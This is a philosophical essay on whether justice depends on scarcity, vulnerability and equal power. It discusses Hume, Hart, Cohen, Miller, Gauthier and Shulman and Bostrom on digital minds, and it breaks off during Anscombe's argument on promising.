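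Some critics would go further and say that we learn nothing about a concept's content by explaining why people have it. In a related objection to Hume, Adam Smith said that if we approved of justice because it was useful, we would praise a just man for the same reason we praise a chest of drawers. *Ideas as Remedies to Inconveniences* defends Hume by distinguishing the motive that started the practice of justice from the motives that keep it going. Self-interest started it, but is too weak to sustain it in a large society, where strangers may never meet again and a clever cheat (Hume's "sensible knave") can profit from the rules while breaking them whenever nobody will notice. The practice survives because people come to disapprove of cheating in itself. They sympathise with its victims, notice how others see their own conduct, and learn from parents and politicians to think of theft as shameful.

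Someone brought up in this way returns a lost purse because it belongs to the woman who dropped it. Scarcity helps explain why he thinks like this, but it is not his reason for returning it. He might keep returning purses long after everyone had more money than they could spend.

So the critics are right that a concept's content can differ from the need it meets, and sometimes it must. Queloz cites the historian E. P. Thompson's point that law can help a ruling class keep its power only if it seems just, which it could not if judges openly put the rulers' interests first.

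The need for a concept is evidence about its content, though not conclusive evidence, and the critics go too far if they deny this. Queloz imagines people in the future who live on vitamin pills and dig up a can opener. They could work out from its shape that its makers needed to open cans, and they could rule out that it was a musical instrument. Similarly, if people needed a concept to settle quarrels over goods, we can expect it to distinguish what is mine from what is yours and to give some ways of telling which is which.

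Some words do include shortage in their meaning. A ration, for example, is a fixed share of something limited. Whether "fair" is like "ration" in this way depends on how people use it. The example of the student with the unfair mark suggests that it isn't, since we can call the mark unfair without supposing that marks are in short supply.

Concepts with different content can also meet the same need. Colonisers often claimed that the people whose land they took had no concept of property. *Ideas as Remedies to Inconveniences* replies that we should look for whatever prevented conflict over goods in those societies. Where land was plentiful and people fought over cattle, there might be strict rules about cattle and none about owning fields. A communist society that had given up bourgeois right might likewise have no word for "right" but still have settled ways of deciding who conducts the orchestra,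 which would serve much of the same purpose.

### What survives when a practice dies

Chivalric honour is a real example of a concept whose practice has died out. The English captured King John II of France at the battle of Poitiers in 1356. Four years later they let him go home to raise his ransom and held his son Louis as one of the hostages. In 1363 Louis broke his word and escaped. John went back to London as a prisoner and died there a few months later. He may also have hoped to renegotiate the ransom, but his contemporaries saw his return as an act of honour.

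A modern reader can also see that Louis dishonoured himself and shamed his father, and that a knight who killed a prisoner after accepting his surrender would have done something worse. She can tell that a clever escape by a prisoner who had given no promise would have been different. She therefore has the concept, at least by a modest standard, even though armoured knights no longer ransom one another.

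She differs from John in what Queloz calls engaged use. People use a concept in an engaged way when they live by it, treating it as giving them reasons and responding to it emotionally. In disengaged use, they understand how others live by it without doing so themselves. Someone who is not Jewish can learn what the Sabbath requires and why it matters to those who keep it, without keeping it. Understanding a concept this way takes some imagination, because users of a thick concept apply it in light of what they value. A reader who thought of honour merely as a list of rules for knights could not say what it required in a situation the list did not mention.

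But the modern reader does lose something. She does not feel that Louis's escape stains her own family, and she would not return to prison because her honour required it. Bernard Williams argued that people can lose knowledge in this way. John knew that staying in France would be dishonourable. The reader can say that this was true in John's terms, and even that he knew it, but she cannot fully share his knowledge because she no longer judges conduct in those terms. Queloz thinks such a loss can be a gain overall. Few people would want chivalric honour back if its contempt for commoners came with it.

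A concept that is no longer used may also lose content. Queloz points out that people often settle what a concept covers by applying it to new cases, and that applying it correctly or incorrectly requires a shared practice that individuals answer to. Knights could argue about whether it was honourable to use a new weapon, and their arguments would shape what honour required from then on. If historians argue today about whether a knight could honourably fly a drone, they may agree on which answer best fits the old cases, but no knights remain to accept or reject it. The concept keeps the meaning it had and stops developing. The step from "no use" to "no meaning" can establish no more than this, unless one follows Wittgenstein further in tying meaning to use.

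The first generation under communism would be in a better position than the modern reader, because they would remember living by the rules they had given up. Their grandchildren would have to learn about those rules from books, but could explain why people once exchanged certificates for hours of work without having to doubt their own way of life. Queloz gives the reverse example of online privacy, a concept that nobody at Charlemagne's court had. The invention of the internet explains the difference, and this gives us no reason to stop using the concept.

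The grandchildren would understand the two bakers better if they still had disputes about other things. A modern reader can follow John's story partly because she still makes promises and feels ashamed when she breaks them. If the grandchildren still took turns at conducting and resented an unfair mark, they could work out what the father of four was complaining about. If they had never had any dispute, they might think he was only saying that his children were hungry.

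## Hart's beings that cannot hurt one another

Marx's communists would have more goods than we have but the same bodies, so they could still kill one another. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined people who have impenetrable shells, like giant land crabs, and draw their food from the air by an internal chemical process. He wrote that rules against violence and basic rules of property would not have the "necessary nonarbitrary status" for them that they have for us.

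Hart was defending legal positivism, the view that a rule can be valid law even if it is wicked. His opponents thought law and morality were necessarily connected. Hart agreed that every legal system overlaps with morality in forbidding murder and theft, and he used the armoured people to explain in what sense this is necessary. As long as we can kill each other and have to grow and store food, any other rules would be pointless without these.

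The story removes two features of human life. The shells stop people from injuring one another, and the food from the air means nobody depends on scarce goods that others could steal. But the armoured people still have needs, since they would die without air. Under a literal reading, a gang could kill someone by walling them up in an airless cave. Hart left such details to science fiction, so we can suppose that these people cannot kill one another by any means, though rockfalls and diseases may still kill them.

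### Five truisms

Hart developed the idea in *Laws and Morals*, chapter IX of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Natural law theorists believed that reason could discover rules that human law ought to follow. Classical theorists based these rules on what they saw as the highest human good. Aristotle thought this good included the exercise of the intellect, and Aquinas thought it included the knowledge of God. Hart thought people disagreed too much about such goods. He kept only the aim of survival, which nearly everyone shares, and asked which rules people with that aim have reason to adopt. He called these rules the minimum content of natural law and based them on five facts that he considered truisms.

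| Fact | What it gives people reason to have | Hart's example of how things could differ |
|---|---|---|
| People sometimes attack each other, and attacks can kill | Rules against killing and violence | Animals with shells, or with no organs for attacking |
| Nobody is strong enough to dominate the others alone for long | A system of mutual restraint and compromise | A few giants who need little rest |
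| People care about others, but only to a limited extent | The same system of restraint | Angels, who would not need it, and devils, who would not keep it |
| Food, clothes and shelter are scarce and take work to get | Some form of property, and rules for exchange and promises | Bodies that take food from the air |
| Some people lack the foresight or self-control to keep the rules | Organised punishment | None |

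Promises come under the fourth truism because people have to divide up their work to produce enough, and then have to exchange goods and services. Like Hume's two farmers, they need some assurance that the other side will do its part later. The fifth truism explains why rules also need organised punishment. Hart thought most people could see the benefits of the rules and were capable of keeping them, whether from self-interest, concern for others or respect for the rules. But everyone is sometimes tempted to break them, and he thought that without punishment many people would give in. Punishment assures everyone else that they will not lose out by obeying.

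Each truism supports a rule in the same way. For violence, the argument runs as follows:

1. People want to survive while living close to one another.
2. They sometimes attack each other, and attacks can kill.
3. Without a rule against violence, a system of rules would not help them survive, so they would have no reason to obey any of it voluntarily.
4. Unless enough people obey voluntarily, nobody can force the rest to obey.
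5. So people who want to survive together have a reason to include a rule against violence in their law and morality.

Hart thought the first step needed no proof. He said that anyone who asks how people should live together already assumes that they want to live, and is not making arrangements for "a suicide club".

Hart's argument is about reasons, so it does not support the origin claim. He gives the example of psychologists who discover that no society can establish a moral code unless its children are fed in a certain way. The feeding would be a cause of the code, but nobody would offer it as a reason for having one. The danger of attack, by contrast, is a reason that people can recognise and act on, even if it played no part in the history of their rules.

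The truisms don't support the meaning claim either. Philosophers of law had argued over whether legal systems have punishments by definition or whether most just happen to have them. Hart rejected both options and proposed a third kind of statement, which is true only as long as human beings and their world keep their main characteristics. He called this "natural necessity". It supports a version of the use claim, limited to particular rules. If our bodies changed enough, a rule against stabbing would become pointless, but the word "law" could keep its meaning.

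The truisms also don't settle whom the rules should protect. Hart points out that slave societies met his minimum, because their rules protected the owners, and enough of the owners cooperated to force everyone else to obey. He also says that people denied this protection would have "every moral reason to revolt". That reason cannot come from the minimum content, since a slave society already has it. So Hart relied on a moral standard beyond what a society needs to survive.

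### What the armoured people would still argue about

The armoured people could still lie, break a promise to visit a sick friend, or mock a child until she hid from everyone, even without violence or theft. Hart does not deny this, since he says only that if people could not hurt each other, "one obvious reason" for the rule against killing would vanish.

His article also gives a reason to expect that some justice would survive. He says that any system of general rules involves the principle of treating like cases alike, which is essential to the concept of justice. Suppose the armoured people carve on a cliff the name of everyone who has sung at their festival, and the carver leaves out a woman he dislikes. He has treated her unfairly, even though she is physically unharmed and the cliff has plenty of room for her name. This is the same kind of injustice as Heller's unfair examination mark.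 The example counts against the claim that justice is useful only where people can injure each other or run short of goods.

Hart also thought that some changes would affect much more than the rules about violence and property. Our bodies change slowly enough for us to recognise one another from year to year. If they changed shape so fast and so irregularly that we could not, he said, "whole ways of thinking and talking" would lapse. A lender could not tell who owed him money, and a court could not tell whom to punish. But people might still understand what a debt was and wish they could find the debtor, so a practice can become impossible while its concept remains intelligible.

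### The vocabulary of harm

Hart also makes a claim about language in *The Concept of Law*, separate from the truisms. Most people want to live, even in great misery, and he thought this wish was built into the concepts they use to describe the world. We could not remove the wish and leave "intact" concepts such as danger and safety, harm and benefit, need and function, or disease and cure.

His reason is that these are thick concepts, which describe things and evaluate them at the same time. If I tell you a bridge is dangerous, I mean that it may kill you and that this is a reason not to cross it. The second part assumes that you want to survive, a wish that people might not have had. To beings who did not care whether they lived or died, the chance that a bridge might collapse would matter no more than its color. They could have a word for bridges that might collapse, but it would not mean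 quite what "dangerous" means to us.

The claim about language supports the meaning claim more directly than the truisms do, because it concerns what the concepts themselves contain. A truism gives people a reason to have a rule, and they could lose that reason and still understand the rule. The armoured people could read our laws against stabbing and see what they forbid. If the claim about language is right, beings with no wish to live would have at most part of our concept of harm. Extending this to justice requires a further premise, that the concept of justice includes the idea of harm or need. That premise is plausible when people are sharing out water in a drought, but less so for the carver and the singer.

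The armoured people would keep these concepts, because they want to live and a rockfall could kill them. Hart's claim is about different beings, who can die but do not mind dying.

On Hart's view, the concept of need depends on what people in general want, so a particular person can still need something without wanting it. He says that food is a need even for someone who refuses it because he wishes to die.

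Plants are a harder case. Hart observes that we still talk about what an acorn requires to grow into an oak, and say that the function of its leaves is to provide it. An oak does not wish for anything. Botanists indifferent to their own survival could presumably still work out what an oak needs. They could also say that the heart's function is to pump blood, while a tumour has no function. Hart could fairly reply that they would be using "need" and "function" only to describe what keeps a living thing going, without implying that this is good, but even then much of the concept would survive.

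Survival is also too narrow a basis for the idea of harm. People who did not mind dying might still hate pain or dread going blind, and so have a use for the word "harm". The concept therefore seems to require that something matters to the people who use it, though not necessarily survival. Even beings to whom nothing mattered might learn how we use the word, as a modern reader can learn about chivalric honour without living by it. Hart's argument is stronger as a claim about living by the concept of harm than as a claim about understanding it.

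### Cohen's argument about facts and principles

Hart's truisms are facts that support rules. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that a fact can support a principle only with the help of another principle, and that the most basic principles do not depend on facts at all. He made this case in the article "Facts and Principles" (2003) and the book *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008). According to *On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen’s Fact-Insensitivity Thesis*, Cohen believed he was contradicting the dominant view in political philosophy, which holds that facts, such as those about human psychology, help to justify even fundamental principles.

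Mandle (2009), in *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)*, quotes Cohen's definitions. A principle is a general directive that tells people what they ought or ought not to do. A fact is any other kind of truth that someone might reasonably think supports a principle. The argument has three premises, which Bertram (2003), in *Cohen on facts and principles*, also sets out:

- Whenever a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does.
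- That explanation involves a more basic principle, which we would still accept if we came to believe that the fact was false.
- The series of explanations does not go on for ever.

Cohen concludes that every principle that depends on a fact also depends on a principle that doesn't depend on any fact. One of his examples is the principle that we should keep our promises. Someone might support it with the fact that people can pursue their projects successfully only if others keep their promises to them. But this fact supports the principle only if we should help people to pursue their projects. That further principle may depend on other facts, in which case we can ask why those facts support it.

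The rule "do not hit anyone with an axe" shows how this applies to the armoured people. Among us, the fact that axe blows kill supports the rule, and the principle "do not kill" explains why that fact supports it. Among the armoured people, an axe blow harms no one, so the rule has no point. But they could still accept that nobody should kill anyone, even though none of them is able to.

"Do not kill" may also depend on a fact, such as that death takes away a life its owner values. If death lasted only one night for some beings, and they then woke up refreshed, killing them might be no worse than making them go to sleep early. So the principle behind "do not kill" may be that we should not take from others what they value without a good reason. If that depends on the fact that such losses make people's lives worse, there is a further principle, that we should not make others' lives worse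 without a good reason. It is hard to think of a fact whose denial would give us grounds to reject this further principle. If some beings' lives could not get worse, it would forbid nothing in our treatment of them, but it would not be false.

A principle that nobody can break may seem a strange sort of directive. Bertram suggests that Cohen can make his ultimate principles conditional, so that they require an action only in worlds where it is possible. Cohen also thought that political philosophers should find out what we ought to think, even if the answer makes no practical difference.

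The third premise is open to challenge. Cohen found it implausible that such questioning could go on forever, and thought that someone who relied on an endless series of principles would not clearly grasp what her principles were. Ypi (2012) argues that Cohen's claim about where the series ends is open to a regress objection. Others have compared his argument to Lewis Carroll's story in which a tortoise refuses to accept any inference until Achilles adds the rule behind it as another premise, so the argument never finishes. Cohen replied that he was asking why a fact supports a principle, not adding premises to an inference, and that once we reach a principle that depends on no fact, there is nothing left to ask about.

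Mandle has a different worry, which starts from Cohen's admission that it is "bewildering" to try to say which principles we would affirm for adults like us who normally lived for only twenty-four hours. Mandle takes this as a sign that our most secure moral judgements assume ordinary facts about human life, and he thinks we should be able to justify general principles by appealing to those judgements. In the discussion of Mandle's essay, the philosopher Tom Hurka replies that this confuses evidence with explanation. We learn about gravity by watching balls fall, but gravity explains why they fall. Similarly, we may be surer that murder is wrong than of any theory of why. This reply seems right, and it leaves Cohen's argument intact as long as the argument is only about explanation.

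Hart and Cohen disagree less than they might seem to. Cohen distinguishes principles from "rules of regulation", which people adopt for their effects and which therefore depend on facts. Hart's minimum content consists of such rules, and he says only that people who want to survive have a reason to adopt them. Cohen's question becomes pressing when someone says that people ought to keep the rules even when they could gain by breaking them, or that a slave has a moral reason to revolt.

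### Miller's reply

In *Justice for Earthlings*, the political theorist Miller (2013) compares Cohen's approach to the crew of the Starship Enterprise deciding on principles of justice in outer space, then working out how to apply them to the inhabitants of each planet they reach. Miller rejects this approach because he thinks political philosophy is "only for the locals", whichever planet they live on. In his view, it is supposed to guide what people do, so it should begin with what those people are like and what they could come to accept.

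Miller's main objection to Cohen is that a fact can support a principle in more than one way. Sometimes a fact and a further principle together entail the principle, as in the example of promises. But a principle can also presuppose a fact. Being a woman supports a runner's claim to enter the women's marathon because only women can enter, though she may have to meet other conditions too. In the same way, Miller says, the principle that people should have liberty presupposes that they can make conscious choices about how to live. A cow cannot imagine being in a different field, so she loses nothing that matters morally if she has no choice of fields. Miller thinks that pointing out this presupposition explains why the principle depends on the fact, without appealing to a deeper principle.

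Cohen could appeal to a deeper principle that any creature capable of conscious choice should have liberty. Miller objects that this only repeats what it was meant to explain. Kofman (2012), in *How Insensitive*, also argues that restating a principle in the form "if this fact holds, then do that" is trivial. The objection would apply to "if you can kill a being, do not kill it", which does not explain why it matters that the being can die. But Cohen can also appeal to the principle that we should not take from others what they value, which does explain why it matters and does not just restate the rule against killing.

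Miller's cow example also helps him less than he thinks. He says that the cow would not be deprived "in a morally relevant way", which seems to assume a principle about which losses matter. Miller could say that this is not a principle in Cohen's sense, because it does not tell anyone what to do. But it is a moral claim, and it does not seem to depend on any fact about cows.

Part of the dispute is about whether a principle should mention certain facts or apply only where those facts hold. *Cohen to the Rescue!* (Pogge 2008) draws this distinction. For example, we could say that "do not kill beings that can die" applies everywhere, or that "do not kill" applies only where beings can die. Both versions would forbid the same acts.

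Cohen's argument gives good reason to think that a moral principle can remain true when a rule based on it becomes pointless, but it does not show that the principle is one of justice. The principles behind "do not kill" were about what people value and how well their lives go, not fairness or what anyone is owed. When Miller reconstructs Hume's argument in Cohen's style, the basic principle is that we should not allow human beings to suffer, and justice is only a means of preventing suffering. A follower of Hume could accept this and still say that we need justice only because of scarcity and limited generosity. Cohen would insist that justice has fundamental principles of its own, but that requires a separate argument.

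Miller makes a good case that principles meant to guide citizens should take account of the facts of their lives, and that we can see this without finding an ultimate principle. But he also says that if the circumstances of human life changed radically, justice would disappear, and people who kept the word "justice" would mean something different by it. This is a version of the meaning claim, and his argument about presuppositions does not establish it. People can understand a rule that excludes them, as men can understand the rule that keeps them out of the women's marathon.

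Suppose one of the armoured people has a child with no shell. The neighbours have never had a rule against hitting, and now they need one, as Miller would expect. But they have seen rockfalls kill people, so they can explain the rule by saying that a blow could kill this child just as a falling rock could kill any of them. If they accept that as a reason, they seem to have understood why killing is wrong before any of them was able to kill.

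## Hume's rational creatures too weak to resist us

In the *Enquiry*, Hume imagined a species that lives among us and can reason, but is so weak in body and mind that it cannot resist us. However badly we provoked these creatures, they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment".

Hume concludes that the "laws of humanity" would bind us to treat these creatures gently, but strictly speaking we would be under no restraint of justice towards them. They could have no property that we had to respect. They would keep their food and shelter only as long as we let them, and would have to immediately hand over anything we wanted. He would not call this a society, because a society "supposes a degree of equality".

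Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, points out that the *Treatise* gave only two conditions for justice, moderate scarcity and limited selfishness, and that Hume added this rough equality of power in the *Enquiry*. Scarcity and selfishness affect everyone in a society at once. Equality of power can hold between some of its members and fail between others, so it supports a version of the scope claim. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

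1. Rules of justice bind people only where the rules are useful.
2. A rule that restrains people's power is useful only if using that power freely would cause some inconvenience.
3. Taking things from creatures who can never resist or retaliate causes no inconvenience.
4. So a rule against taking from them would be useless, and would not bind us.

The third step is true only for the strong. The creatures would find it very inconvenient to lose their food. Rules of property help nobody in Hume's worlds of plenty and extreme want, but here they would greatly help the creatures. Hume says that justice gets its merit from its usefulness to the public, so his conclusion follows only if the creatures are not part of the public. He gives no independent reason to leave them out. He could answer that people will not adopt a rule unless those with the power to break it gain by keeping it. That may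 be true, and it would help explain which rules people are likely to have, but it doesn't settle whether the creatures have a just complaint.

### Whether Hume endorsed the exclusion

Hume compares the imaginary species with three real groups. He says animals are "plainly" in this situation, and leaves it to others to decide how far animals can reason. Europeans in the Americas were so much more powerful than the native peoples that they were "tempted" to imagine themselves in the same position, and threw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". Men in many nations have reduced women to something like slavery. The men are strong enough to keep this up when they unite, but Hume thinks women usually have enough charm and skill to divide them and share in the rights of society.

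Hume seems to deny that native peoples and women are in the position of these weaker creatures. He calls the treatment of women a "severe tyranny", and he says the Europeans were "tempted" to imagine themselves so superior to native peoples, which suggests that they were wrong. But they may have been wrong only about the extent of their superiority. If they had been as superior as they imagined, nothing in the passage would have made it unjust to rob the people they met, though it would still have been inhumane. Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection*, finds it difficult to know how Hume would have shown that the Europeans were unjust as well as inhumane, because Hume says no more about the case.

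Baier thinks Hume added the new condition because he had been thinking about women. The *Treatise* had discussed the strict rules of chastity that society imposes on them, which made it natural to ask whether women had any part in making those rules. On her most charitable reading, Hume is warning that nobody can depend on the rules of the strong to protect the weak, not giving the strong permission to use their power. She also points out that people can benefit from rules they had no part in making, as children do when laws that adults agree on give them rights.

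Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, reports several attempts by other readers to limit which beings the passage excludes. Simon Hope thinks that the word "species" rules out so great a gap between human beings, because they all depend on each other. Jacqueline Taylor agrees that human beings can make their resentment felt, but adds "except in extreme cases", which are the cases that worry Hume's critics. Arthur Kuflik suggests that the creatures are incapable of *effective* resistance. This makes better sense of the comparison with animals, since an animal such as a cornered boar does resist.

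Limongi, in *Asymmetries of power and frontiers of justice in Hume's philosophy*, reads the passage as being about how the boundaries of justice widen as people become civilised. Hume does describe such a process shortly afterwards. Rules of justice begin inside families, extend to a whole society when families unite, and extend further when separate societies find it useful to deal with each other. But he also says the rules lose their force one step beyond the point where they are useful, so the process would bring in only peoples with something to trade or the means to fight.

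In *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, a section of his *Theories of Justice*, the political philosopher Brian Barry (1989) suggests a different use for Hume's conditions, as an account of when moral restraints will actually be effective. He says that, read this way, they explain a great deal, including why victorious armies killed and enslaved the people they defeated, why European settlers in North America and Australia almost exterminated the native peoples, and how humans have treated other animals. This seems the best use of the passage, and it is close to Baier's reading. But Hume goes further and says which obligations we would and would not have.

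### A neighbour who cannot retaliate

The earlier example of two neighbours shows why the rule fails here. Each neighbour got 3 a round if both respected each other's goods, 5 for seizing alone and 1 if both seized. Fear of retaliation could deter equals from seizing each other's goods.

Now suppose one neighbour is too weak to seize anything or defend what he has. The stronger one gets 3 each round if he respects the weaker one's goods and 5 if he seizes them, whatever the weaker one does. The table shows the stronger neighbour's total over all rounds, where *d* is again how much each round counts compared with the one before.

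| *d* | Always respects | Seizes from an equal, who then retaliates for ever | Always seizes from someone who cannot retaliate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 50 |

The stronger neighbour gains 2 in every round by breaking the rule against someone who cannot retaliate, so his total gain is 2/(1 − *d*). This total rises with *d*, so although patience makes him more willing to leave an equal alone, it also increases what he gains from robbing the weak.

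The example also shows how much power a weaker neighbour needs. Suppose that after the first theft he can make every later round worse for the thief by some amount *c*. The thief gains 2 at once, and in each later round gets 5 − *c* instead of 3. Respecting is at least as good for him as seizing if

*d*(*c* − 2)/(1 − *d*) ≥ 2, which simplifies to *dc* ≥ 2.

Between the original neighbours *c* is 4, so *d* must be at least ½, as before. If *c* is 2 or less, no value of *d* below 1 is high enough. So the weaker neighbour must be able to make the thief lose more than he gains by stealing, but he need not be anyone's equal. Refusing to produce anything worth stealing would not be enough, because the thief would still get the 3 he would have had by being honest. Hume's creatures cannot make the thief lose anything, so for them *c* is 0.

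### How well humanity protects the weak

The stronger neighbour might also leave the weaker one alone out of kindness, but with these payoffs he would have to value the weaker one's gains at least two thirds as much as his own. Hume leaves the weak creatures to rely on kindness, which he thinks is not strong enough to keep ordinary neighbours from robbing each other.

Sugden defends Hume by arguing that being outside justice does not put anyone outside morality. In the *Treatise*, Hume says that a father has a duty to care for his children and that a rich man has a moral obligation to share some of his surplus with people in need. Sugden thinks that Hume considers the father's duty as strict as the duty to repay a debt. He also notes that the law in eighteenth-century Britain required every parish to support its destitute inhabitants through local property taxes. On his reading, justice and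 humanity differ in what causes the feelings behind them, not in how strongly they bind us.

Zagorac replies that humanity still leaves too much to the stronger party's discretion. People can feel for any creature that suffers, but they mostly act for those close to them. Humanity also does not settle how much they must do or which of the weaker party's interests they must consider. And "gentle usage" leaves the inequality in place. A kind master might feed his servants well for years and not ask whether he should be their master.

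Michael Ridge (2011) argues in *Hume, The Circumstances of Justice, and Paternalism* that the appeal to humanity, Hume's best reply to the usual objections, exposes him to the charge of "an odious form of paternalism". In Ridge's example, as Zagorac describes it, people on a spaceship with advanced technology find rational beings whose planet faces an ecological disaster. The travellers can take them to another planet, where they would live just as well, but they refuse to leave. The travellers move them by force, convinced that they are doing good. If only humanity governs what the travellers do, it is hard to see what is wrong with this, since they acted out of concern for the inhabitants' welfare. Humanity alone does not seem to give the inhabitants a right to refuse.

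Pollock (2016) argues that Hume's creatures fall outside justice because they cannot feel "the pain of dependence", the unease of being completely in others' power. Anyone who could feel it would have reason to resent being left out. If the creatures do not mind being dependent, it may be acceptable to decide for them, as adults do for small children. But Hume says only that they could never make us feel the *effects* of their resentment, which suggests that they may well feel it. We can also imagine equally weak creatures who hate their dependence. If justice covers them, then lacking power does not exclude anyone from it.

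Their resentment also matters for the meaning claim, because a creature that resents a theft thinks of it as a wrong, and not only as bad luck like a failed harvest. Weak creatures could apparently think this even if they never had the power to act on it. So power does not seem necessary for understanding a complaint of injustice, though it may affect whether the complaint gets results.

### Justice as mutual advantage

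In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that justice is a matter of mutual advantage. People can often do better if everyone accepts some limits on how they pursue their own interests. For Gauthier, justice consists of the limits that rational people would agree to because each expects to gain. The theory is attractive because it can give a reason to be just even to someone who cares about nobody else. But it gives that person no reason to accept limits for the sake of beings who can add nothing to his gains. Gauthier admitted this in a passage that Sugden quotes, writing that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality".

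Barry objected that we ordinarily think justice matters most where power is most unequal, whereas on Gauthier's theory it stops applying there. He preferred to ask what terms people could reasonably accept if nobody could use superior bargaining power to get their way.

In a 1990 article, Allen Buchanan called views like Gauthier's "justice as reciprocity". He contrasted them with "subject-centred" views, on which a person's basic rights depend on facts about her, such as her needs, and not on what she can do for others or to them. He also argued that whether someone can contribute depends partly on how other people have organized society. A man who cannot walk may be unable to work in a village that lives by hunting, but could keep the accounts in a trading town. If people choose arrangements that leave him with nothing to offer, he can ask whether that choice was fair, and they cannot answer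 simply by pointing out that he contributes nothing.

Martha Nussbaum objects in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that theories of this kind conflate the people who choose the principles of justice with the people the principles are for. A woman with a severe cognitive disability might be unable to bargain over how to share out medical care, but she can still get less of it than she should. Together with Baier's similar point about children, this makes a strong case against using power or productivity to decide whom justice covers. Gauthier could reply that people who love a disabled child will bargain on the child's behalf, but that would leave an unwanted orphan with no claim.

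Peter Vanderschraaf thinks a theory of mutual advantage can include people who cannot contribute. Sugden explains Vanderschraaf's argument with a model based on collections that some British workers held for sick colleagues before the welfare state. In each period, one randomly chosen member falls ill and the others decide whether to pay. Anyone who refuses to help a member in good standing loses his own good standing, and the others need not help him until he has paid again. Vanderschraaf adds members who can never pay and a rule that they always count as in good standing.

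Suppose a group has ten members, one of whom can never pay. Each week one of the ten falls ill, and each able member who is well pays 1, which is worth 3 to the patient. On average, an able member pays in nine weeks out of ten and receives 24 in the other, a gain of 1.5 a week. If the group excluded the member who can't pay, the gain would be 1.6. An able member who refuses to pay for that member saves 1, but he then has a one-in-ten chance of falling ill the next week and losing the 24 he would have received, an average loss of 2.4. It is in his interest to pay as long as the scheme is likely enough to continue.

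Vanderschraaf concludes that duties to vulnerable people can be part of a system of mutual advantage. Sugden disagrees, because the other nine gain nothing from including the tenth, and if there were only two people and only one could ever help, they would not have made such an agreement. He thinks the nine include the tenth out of humanity, or because the existing rule "everyone who is well should pay" easily grows into "everyone who is well should pay if they can".

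Sugden seems right about this. The group could run the scheme with or without the tenth member, so mutual advantage gives them no reason to prefer either. But the model shows that weak people can be secure without being able to retaliate, as long as the strong hold one another to the rule. The same could be true of Hume's creatures. Sugden doubts that it matters whether we call such a rule one of justice, but it would matter to the tenth member if the others voted to drop him. He would want to know whether they were withdrawing a kindness or taking away something he was owed.

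### Sharing a finite planet

Some defenders of ecological justice, the view that we owe justice to the rest of nature, use Hume's conditions to argue that we owe justice to animals, the opposite of his conclusion. They ask how all living things can share a finite planet, whereas Hume asked how people in one society can make their possessions secure. Land and fresh water are scarce, people do little for other species, and human activity can ruin other creatures' lives, as when a warming climate harms polar bears. These defenders drop the condition of equal power because it belonged to Hume's question about property. They conclude that justice extends to everything that depends on the planet's limited resources, including plants.

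One difficulty is that scarcity between species is often severe. A bear that lives on salmon cannot eat unless salmon die, so no way of sharing could meet the needs of both. Hume thought the rules of property no longer apply when scarcity is this severe. Defenders of ecological justice reply that questions of justice can remain even when there is not enough for everyone, as when hospitals decide who gets a donor kidney. They accept that no arrangement between species could be perfectly just, and that a person with a salmonella infection may kill the bacteria with antibiotics.

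The reply about kidneys is good, but the argument has a larger gap. If a farmer and an oak need the same water, their needs conflict, but concluding that the oak has a claim to some of it requires the further premise that living things matter morally for their own sake, even if they feel and want nothing. Someone who rejects that premise can accept all the facts about shared dependence and still deny that we owe the oak anything. If we accept it, we already have a reason to consider the oak, and Hume's conditions add only that we will need some way of setting priorities.

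### Beings far stronger than us

Barry, as Zagorac reports, pointed out that humans would be in the position of the weak creatures if we met a species with much more advanced technology. On Hume's reasoning, the newcomers should treat us gently, but would do us no injustice by taking our land. Barry thought that Hume would also have to say that justice was suspended among humans themselves. This does not seem to follow. Hume says that the weak creatures could have no property "exclusive of such arbitrary lords", which means no property that they could hold against the lords. Two farmers could still benefit from a rule against robbing each other, as long as the newcomers left them some possessions.

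The newcomers might not need us either. Hume imagines a species whose members can each survive and reproduce alone, and says that such a being would be "as much incapable of justice, as of social discourse". But the members of that species don't interact, whereas newcomers who took our land would affect us even if they had no reason to cooperate with us.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020) discusses conscious machine minds whose claims might exceed ours, whatever their power, because they could get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten such minds for a year, Shulman and Bostrom argue, that would be a powerful reason to favour the digital minds when energy was scarce. They also consider minds with a higher moral status than ours, a possibility they call controversial. A theory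 based on bargaining would limit such minds to what their bargaining power could win. But Shulman and Bostrom think this approach comes "perilously close to 'might makes right'" and gives no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable whatever their power. Such a theory would protect humans from these minds only as long as humans had the stronger position.

Gauthier could accept that beings far stronger than us would owe us no justice, so the reversed case does not refute him, but it does make it easier to see what is hard to accept about his view. Suppose the newcomers moved everyone off the Earth by force because they sincerely, and correctly, believed we would be better off elsewhere. We could hardly accuse them of being unkind. We would probably say they had no right to decide this for us, and that complaint does not seem to depend on whether we could have fought back.

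## Foot's beings who need no promises, and McDowell's rational wolf

A theory that bases justice on bargaining leaves out people who have nothing to offer. The philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Philippa Foot wanted to base justice on need without excluding these people. They asked what human beings need as a kind of living thing, rather than what each person can gain from his neighbours. Foot concluded that justice is a virtue because human life goes badly without it, much as an owl's life goes badly if it can't see in the dark.

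### Aristotelian necessity

Aristotle said that in one sense of the word, a thing is "necessary" if without it we cannot obtain some good or avoid some evil. Vogler (2020), in *Aristotelian Necessity*, cites Aquinas's explanation of Aristotle's examples. A patient has to take his medicine because otherwise he will stay ill, even if he would survive without it. A merchant has to sail to Aegina because otherwise he will not get his money. Anscombe brought this idea into modern ethics, and Foot named it "Aristotelian necessity". It covers more than what a being needs to avoid harm, since the merchant may already be comfortable and only want to be richer. So an argument that justice is necessary in this sense has to identify a good that matters more than the merchant's profit.

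Anscombe (1969), in *On Promising and its Justice*, applied the idea to promises. Her argument, which Nieswandt (2016), in *Anscombe on the Sources of Normativity*, quotes and defends, runs roughly as follows:

1. People often need to get other people to do things.
2. Few people have authority over everyone whose help they need, or can reward or hurt them at no cost to themselves, or inspire enough affection.
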